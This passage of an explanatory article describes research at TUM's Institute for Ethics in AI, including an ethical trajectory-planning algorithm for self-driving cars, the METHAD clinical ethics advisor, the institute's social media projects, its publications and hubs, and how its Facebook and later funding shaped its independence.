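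The Bayes principle alone, which minimises total risk, did almost as well as the combined principles for pedestrians and cyclists and slightly better for everyone else. Combining the principles therefore added little in these scenarios, though with so few accidents the small differences could be due to chance. Capping acceptable risk at 10⁻⁵ had a larger effect, reducing the ethical planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, roughly ten times the gap between the ethical and selfish planners.

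### Who should set the weights

The 2022 paper leaves society to decide the weights and the risk ceiling. In 2021 Geisslinger and colleagues had discussed two proposals from other researchers: one compulsory setting for all cars, or an "ethical knob" that lets each owner choose between altruism and egoism, with higher insurance premiums for egoists. The formula works with either. Krügel and Uhl (2022) found that participants in a German survey were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users, which eases the concern that owners given a knob would choose to be protected at all costs.

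Geisslinger's own survey asked nine questions, each about two strangers and two ways of dividing risk between them. Across 247 usable responses, the average weights were 53.5% for Bayes, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. About 80% of the participants were men, and most were Germans in their twenties. Geisslinger had reached them largely through LinkedIn and the journal article. He acknowledged that the sample was unrepresentative and that an average is a compromise rather than a consensus.

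The participants gave maximin a third of the weight when they compared abstract strangers, but in simulated traffic maximin alone caused nearly twice as much harm as Bayes alone. They might have answered differently if they had known that, and a larger sample would not solve this problem.

The survey also did not cover responsibility. In the invented example, the car takes path B under the survey weights. This changes if the cyclist has just run a red light and somebody has set r at 0.5 for that offence. Without the maximin term, which is the same on both paths, the cost is then about 0.0043 for A and 0.0047 for B. The car therefore takes path A, which doubles the cyclist's chance of a collision. Geisslinger conceded that people might see this as a kind of punishment, and left the values of r to future research.

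A TUM interview with Lütge about the commission's rules, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, has the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Kirchmair and Paulo responded to the algorithm in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). Hölzer's *Enter Technico* (2025) recounts that they later argued in a book that the public must decide whom cars save. That would be more democratic than leaving the decision to engineers, but somebody would still have to write the consultation questions and choose the principles. It is also hard to reconcile with the commission's rule 8, since a public vote, like an engineer's decision, would fix the answer before anyone knew the situation.

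### Does the formula offset victims?

In 2021 Geisslinger and colleagues applied their formula to the trolley problem by setting every probability and every harm to 1. The equality and maximin terms then have the same value for both tracks, so only the Bayes term affects the choice, and the car kills one person instead of five as long as that term's weight, w_B, is above zero. They noted that this choice agrees with most people's intuition. It also looks like the offsetting of victims that rule 9 forbids, because the victims are already known.

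Geisslinger replied in the thesis that the algorithm does not treat dilemmas as a separate category, since it balances risks at every moment. That is accurate, but it means the algorithm continues the same calculation as the probabilities approach 1, where the commission's justification no longer applies. Geisslinger also argued on legal grounds that a program to minimise casualties is at least defensible if it reduces every road user's risk equally, and considered this condition met. The simulation does not support this. Compared with the standard planner, harm fell for all groups, but by 23% for the self-driving car and 81% for pedestrians and cyclists.

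### Rough estimates and untested parts

The harm estimate is necessarily rough. H is the probability of an injury of grade three or higher on a standard medical scale, so it does not separate a serious injury from a death. The researchers chose this measure because they did not want to decide whether death is always worse than a lifelong disability. A self-driving car also cannot detect how many people are in another vehicle or whether they are wearing seat belts, so the estimate treats a full car the same as one with only a driver.

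The other road users in the simulation followed fixed courses and never reacted to the car, so the researchers could not test the responsibility principle, which is probably the most contentious part of the method. Fixed courses also distort the results for cautious driving, because a simulated driver will run into a car that slows down. The planner allows for errors only in its predictions of where others will go, not in what the car's sensors detect.

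The algorithm had not run on a real car when Geisslinger submitted the thesis in October 2023. The prototype took about 2.7 milliseconds per path on one core of a laptop processor, or 0.27 seconds for 100 paths, but the car needs a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Geisslinger expected faster code and parallel computing to solve this, and planned to put the risk functions on TUM's research vehicle, EDGAR.

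Other researchers have since taken up the method. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) keeps the idea of scoring paths by ethical principles and tries to improve the predictions used to calculate the collision probabilities. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) cites both the algorithm and Kirchmair and Paulo's response, but proposes judging paths by human reasons.

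### What the papers say about their funding

The 2021 and 2022 papers both disclose financial support from the IEAI and state that the authors' opinions "do not necessarily reflect the views of the IEAI or its partners". The disclaimer is a little odd in the 2021 paper, since Lütge was one of its authors. Neither statement names Facebook, so readers could not tell from them that the company funded the institute. Nothing in the formulas or results appears to favour Facebook, but the company had no obvious commercial interest in how cars divide risk between cyclists and passengers, so the project is a poor test of whether the institute would publish findings that its donor disliked.

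## Other research, publications, partners and later funding

The driving project was one of 27 that the institute listed in the spring of 2024. The others include projects on diabetes care, mining, legal software and the digital transformation of universities in Senegal. When IEAI released its second annual report, it said it had 17 projects in seven research clusters at the end of 2021.

The institute usually has people from different fields lead a project together. A medical ethicist, Alena Buyx, and an engineer, Klaus Diepold, led one on ethical advice for doctors. Massimo Fornasier, a mathematician, and Jürgen Pfeffer, who uses computers to study social networks, worked together on outrage in social media. The psychologist Anna Baumert received a three-year grant to study how AI might respond to people who misbehave online and ran the project with Jens Grossklags, TUM's professor for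 cyber trust, according to the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods' *Personalized AI-based Interventions Against Online Norm Violations*. Urs Gasser, a legal scholar, leads a project with Anna Keune, who studies learning, and Matthias Grabmair, who works on legal technology. They have written classroom scenarios to help teachers and young people think about the ethics of AI, and IEAI funds the work.

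### An ethics adviser for hospitals

In their METHAD (medical ethical advisor) project, Buyx and Diepold studied whether software could help doctors with the moral dilemmas that hospital ethics committees discuss. According to IEAI's *METHAD*, they planned to test several kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards or works out someone's goals from their behaviour. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) instead used a simpler model called a fuzzy cognitive map. It can learn from few examples, and people can read what it has learned.

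The map is a network of 21 nodes with 54 connections. Some nodes stand for facts about a case, such as whether the patient is an adult. Others stand for three principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard in medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. Meier and colleagues left out the two philosophers' fourth principle, justice, because countries disagree about how to share medical resources fairly, so the user still has to decide whether a treatment costs too much.

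A doctor, ideally together with the patient, enters 20 details of the case, including how much longer or better the patient might live with the treatment, how likely that is, and how closely any written instructions from the patient fit the situation. For each node, the program multiplies the value of every node that feeds into it by the strength of the connection, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. It repeats this until the numbers settle. The last node's final value is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour), and 0.5 or above counts as approval.

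The ethicists on the team advised on which nodes to include and which to connect. The programmers set the strengths of the connections with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random guesses, keeps those closest to the known answers, and combines and mutates them over many generations.

"Known answers" are hard to establish in ethics. Meier and colleagues took 69 cases from published collections, and where a book suggested no solution, the team's own ethicists decided what a hospital committee would most likely have recommended. METHAD therefore learned to imitate committees, whose decisions Meier and colleagues acknowledged are not morally objective.

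They trained the program on two thirds of the cases, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this with three different splits. METHAD agreed with the ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. The gap suggests that some of what it learned applied only to the training cases. Each test set had only about 23 cases, so a single case could change the result by more than four percentage points. A useful comparison would be how often a much simpler rule, such as always doing what the patient wants, would have matched the ethicists.

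The program had most trouble with competent patients who refuse a treatment that would help them greatly, like Jehovah's Witnesses who decline a blood transfusion. Its scores for treating such patients against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers. It had learned from many of its training cases to recommend treatment when the gain in life expectancy was large and the side effects were few. The researchers reduced the error by adding more examples in which autonomy decides the matter.

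The repair seems incomplete. Most ethicists think a competent patient's refusal settles the matter, however large the benefit, but the map can only give refusal more weight against the benefit. A large enough benefit might still outweigh a refusal in some untested combination of circumstances. Meier and colleagues presented METHAD as a proof of concept and said it would need hundreds more cases.

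### Projects on social media and other Facebook products

Research on social media is a better test than METHAD or the driving project of whether the institute would study its donor's business. For the count here, a project qualifies if its title or description shows that it deals with social media, online advertising or another product that Facebook sold. IEAI's *Previous Research Projects* had 15 titles in March 2024 and IEAI's *Current Research Projects* had 13 in April, with one title on both lists. Of the 27 different projects, three qualify (11%):

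- *Online Firestorms and Resentment Propagation on Social Media*
- *Online-Offline Spillovers*
- *Personalized AI-based Interventions Against Online Norm Violations*

A looser definition would add two projects, one on consumer acceptance of an AI recommender system and one on the behaviour of large language models, which Meta also makes. The total would then be five of the 27 projects (19%). None of the 27 appears to be about advertising, which brings in nearly all of Facebook's revenue. The three social media projects had all finished by 2024, and the list of current projects included no new ones on the subject. Six of the 15 earlier projects were about COVID-19 or other health crises, more than were about social media.

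The firestorms project studied sudden waves of outrage against a person, a company or a campaign. According to IEAI's *Online Firestorms and Resentment Propagation on Social Media*, Fornasier and Pfeffer wanted to explain mathematically how simple reactions between individuals add up to hostility in a large group, and how someone might notice and dampen it early. In *Against the Others! Detecting Moral Outrage in Social Media Networks*, Strathern, Schoenfeld and colleagues examined 21 Twitter firestorms, looking for the moment when the wording of the tweets changed. They found that linguistic cues alone were enough to detect an outbreak early. Because they started from events already known to be firestorms, it is harder to tell how often the method would raise a false alarm on an ordinary day. The project's other publications include work on online misogyny and on networks of "haters", and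 a purely mathematical paper on an optimisation method.

In the spillovers project, Pfeffer and Matthias Uhl, then at the technical university in Ingolstadt, asked whether what happens to people online changes how they behave offline. IEAI's *Online-Offline Spillovers* describes a two-stage experiment in which the researchers would vary how much attention participants received on social media, then bring them into a laboratory. They expected participants who got a lot of attention to become more politically polarised, and also wanted to know whether attention weakens people's commitment to truth. Only one of the four papers listed for the project has a title about online behaviour, *The Polarizing Impact of Continuous Presence on Users' Behavior*, which is also listed under the firestorms project. The other three are about dictator games (in which one person divides money with another), autonomous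 systems in dilemmas, and people's preference for human moral discretion over fair algorithms.

Baumert and Grossklags's project on automated messages to people who spread false news also covered cyberbullying. IEAI's *Personalized AI-Based Interventions Against Online Norm Violations* lists two publications, one on moral courage and one on when bystanders punish a wrong they are unsure about. Both seem to be about human psychology in general.

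None of the three project descriptions names or criticises Facebook. The firestorms team came closest to criticising it by considering how AI-driven algorithms can "produce and reinforce new dynamics" on social media, which is a criticism of platforms in general. The other two teams looked mainly at users. The platforms that the researchers do name tend to be Facebook's competitors. The firestorms team studied Twitter, and IEAI announced that the team had also supervised a thesis on right-wing hate speech on the platform. A 2026 article by the institute's psychology group is about therapy jargon on TikTok.

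Pfeffer's team might well have chosen Twitter whoever funded the work, because in those years the company gave researchers much easier access to its users' posts than Facebook did. Even so, the institute's publications on the harms of social media hardly cover its donor's platforms.

### Publications and the textbook

The institute publishes most of its findings as peer-reviewed articles in academic journals and conference proceedings. The METHAD paper received more scrutiny than usual because the *American Journal of Bioethics* published open commentaries on it by other scholars.

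The institute also publishes research briefs for readers outside universities, each introducing one topic. One from August 2021 was about why some cultures accepted AI surveillance against COVID-19 more readily than others, and one from October 2023 was about the risks of AI in mental healthcare. Lütge calls the briefs "policy-focused". White papers and project reports, such as a 2026 sheet of good practice for using virtual reality in engineering courses, give more practical advice. It is difficult to say how much any of these publications have influenced policy.

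The IEAI has published four annual reports, for 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023/2024 combined. The institute describes them as an opportunity to "highlight and celebrate our accomplishments", so they are probably better evidence of what it did than of what went wrong.

The best-known book connected with the institute is *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI*, a short textbook for beginners that Lütge wrote with Christoph Bartneck, Alan Wagner and Sean Welsh. Springer published it in 2020, and it is free to read online. It explains what AI and ethics are, then covers trust and fairness, liability for harm caused by these systems, risks for businesses, privacy, and the psychology of how people treat robots. It also has chapters on self-driving cars and military uses of AI.

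IEAI lists the book in Lütge's biography, but it is better regarded as the work of its four authors than as the institute's. A German version, *Ethik in KI und Robotik*, came out in 2019, the year the institute opened and presented its first projects, so the authors cannot have drawn on those projects' results. None of the other three authors was a TUM researcher. The book still gave the institute a useful introduction to its field, co-written by its director.

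### Networks and the Responsible AI Forum

The institute helped to found the Global AI Ethics Consortium and the Responsible AI Network – Africa in its first full year, and it belongs to both. Lütge wrote in *Announcing the Release of the IEAI 2020 Annual Report* that the institute had "led the way" in creating them.

The consortium brings together researchers from several countries and first worked on the ethics of using data and AI against the pandemic, which probably explains why so many of the institute's early projects were about COVID-19. The consortium's present membership and activity are less clear. In April 2024 the institute's website had a section for a repository of the consortium's material, but by November 2026 the site's menu no longer included it.

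The institute set up the Africa network with Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Kumasi, Ghana. The network is meant to connect people who work on responsible AI in Africa, where researchers often have to apply ethical guidelines that Europeans and Americans wrote for their own conditions. The institute's work on Africa also includes the project on Senegalese universities. In April 2023 it signed a letter of intent with the Cape Verde Smart City Foundation, as IEAI's *News* reported, but such a letter only states that two parties hope to work together and is weak evidence that they did.

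The Responsible AI Forum is the institute's main conference. It took place in 2021, 2023 and May 2026, the last time at the Amerikahaus in Munich. The opening panel, which included Lütge, discussed what people were missing in conversations about responsible AI. Another panel, included in IEAI's *Event Videos*, compared how people in different cultures experience AI. The institute also awarded travel grants to speakers, including one for a track on generative AI and the values of society.

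The institute has also tried less academic formats. In a project called MoralPLai, researchers turned their work on AI ethics into a play, *The Third Voice*. In July 2026, the institute announced that it would adapt the play into German with the University of Bayreuth, a victim support group and an open-air theatre in Trebgast.

### The hubs of 2026

By late November 2026 the institute had organised part of its work into three "hubs": AI in Finance, Psyche.AI, and Space and Defense AI. Its website showed no hubs in April 2024.

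Psyche.AI, a hub run by the institute's associate research director, Auxane Boch, studies the psychology of dealing with machines. IEAI's *Psyche.AI* lists 24 publications by the hub, on social robots, video games, virtual reality and social media. They include an essay on the risks and possible benefits of AI that deceives people, and free software for putting chatbots into virtual reality. Nine date from 2026 and the rest go back as far as 2020, so the hub has mostly collected earlier work under a new name, although nine publications in a year is respectable for a small group. A project under way since 2024 is developing a way to assess the psychological effects of interactive systems across cultures.

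The finance hub's output is harder to establish. The institute's known work in this area includes a four-hour workshop on accountability for AI in financial services, held as part of a project with the Japanese technology company Fujitsu. Participants from insurance, fintech and other financial firms tried to agree on how to measure whether an AI application is ethical.

The earlier research closest to the space and defence hub is a project on AI that interprets satellite images. IEAI's *Artificial Intelligence for Earth Observation* lists privacy, data portability and fairness as concerns, both in collecting images and in using them. The institute's military work has mainly consisted of events. In February 2025, alongside the Munich Security Conference, it co-hosted a panel on AI in war and the protection of civilians. According to IEAI (2025), the speakers included the head of the Center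 for Civilians in Conflict and a professor at the German armed forces' university in Munich. A discussion of military ethics, announced in IEAI's *Thinking About Ethical Use of AI in the Military* (2025), followed that September. David Barnes, one of the institute's visiting researchers in 2026, is a retired US Army brigadier general who now heads the company Empowering AI.

A panel on protecting civilians is a sensible event for an ethics institute to hold, and none of this makes the institute a defence contractor. But arms and space companies have at least as much reason as Facebook to want a good reputation for ethics, so it would be useful to know who pays for the hub.

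### Where the money came from after the first grant

Facebook's five-year funding should have ended around the start of 2024. It is unclear whether the company, now Meta, paid every instalment or gave anything more afterwards. IEAI names Meta first among its "past and current supporters and partners", but gives no sums or dates. The wording does not show which of them are current or which gave money.

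In March 2022 IEAI (2022) invited applications for two to four small projects, with up to €50,000 each for at most a year, and up to three large ones, with up to €300,000 each for at most three years. It particularly encouraged applicants whose partners could match the funding. IEAI later announced that it had awarded over €1.3 million over three years to seven projects, on subjects including education, law, mining and transport. The projects brought in 15 new project leaders from TUM and partners from the University of Ulm, Harvard and Paris. They were probably selected through the 2022 call, which allowed at most seven projects, although the total awarded exceeds the call's combined limit of €1.1 million.

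By then, the institute had committed at least €3.6 million to research, including roughly €2.3 million for the first projects in 2019. Facebook's first payment, the only one the gift letter guaranteed, was worth about €1.3 million. Later payments from Facebook are the most likely source of the remaining €2.3 million or more, since TUM would have been unlikely to announce a new round of three-year grants if it had lost its main donor and not found a replacement. This is only an inference, because the institute also receives support from TUM, the Bavarian government, research agencies and other companies.

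Besides Meta, the institute names Fujitsu, IBM, the insurer Munich Re and the testing company TÜV SÜD among its corporate supporters and partners. Fujitsu, whose role is the clearest, set out with the institute to find practical ways to settle who is accountable for what an AI system does. In India Education Diary's *TUM and Fujitsu launch new collaboration*, Lütge said that companies with a clear idea of accountability "will be more eager to implement" AI systems. That is plausible, and it also suits Fujitsu, which sells such systems. It is not clear how much Fujitsu has paid. TÜV SÜD's product-testing subsidiary signed a letter of intent with the institute in April 2023, which does not by itself show that any money was paid. TÜV SÜD would have an interest in the subject anyway, since it could earn money from certifying AI.

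The institute also receives public money from the European Union's Horizon programme and the German research ministry, and names both as supporters. The largest published figure is for AIRIS, an EU project on generative AI for biomedical research that the institute announced in July 2026. IEAI's *AIRIS* (2026) gives a total budget of €16.9 million. This is more than twice Facebook's gift, but it is shared among all the partners, which the ATHENA Research Center in Greece coordinates. The institute's Alexander Kriebitz leads only the part on ethics, and the announcement does not give the institute's share. IEAI's *Project PIs* notes that the Gerda Henkel Stiftung, a private foundation, supports another researcher, Catarina Fontes, through its programme on democracy.

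The wider range of funders should make the institute less vulnerable to any one of them than it was in 2019. How much less depends on the size of each contribution, which the list of supporters does not include.

IEAI's *Statement of Integrity* commits the institute to all of TUM's codes of conduct, policies and regulations when doing research and communicating the results. The commitment is worthwhile but offers limited reassurance about donors, because TUM's fundraising code had not prevented the gift letter from including the director clause.
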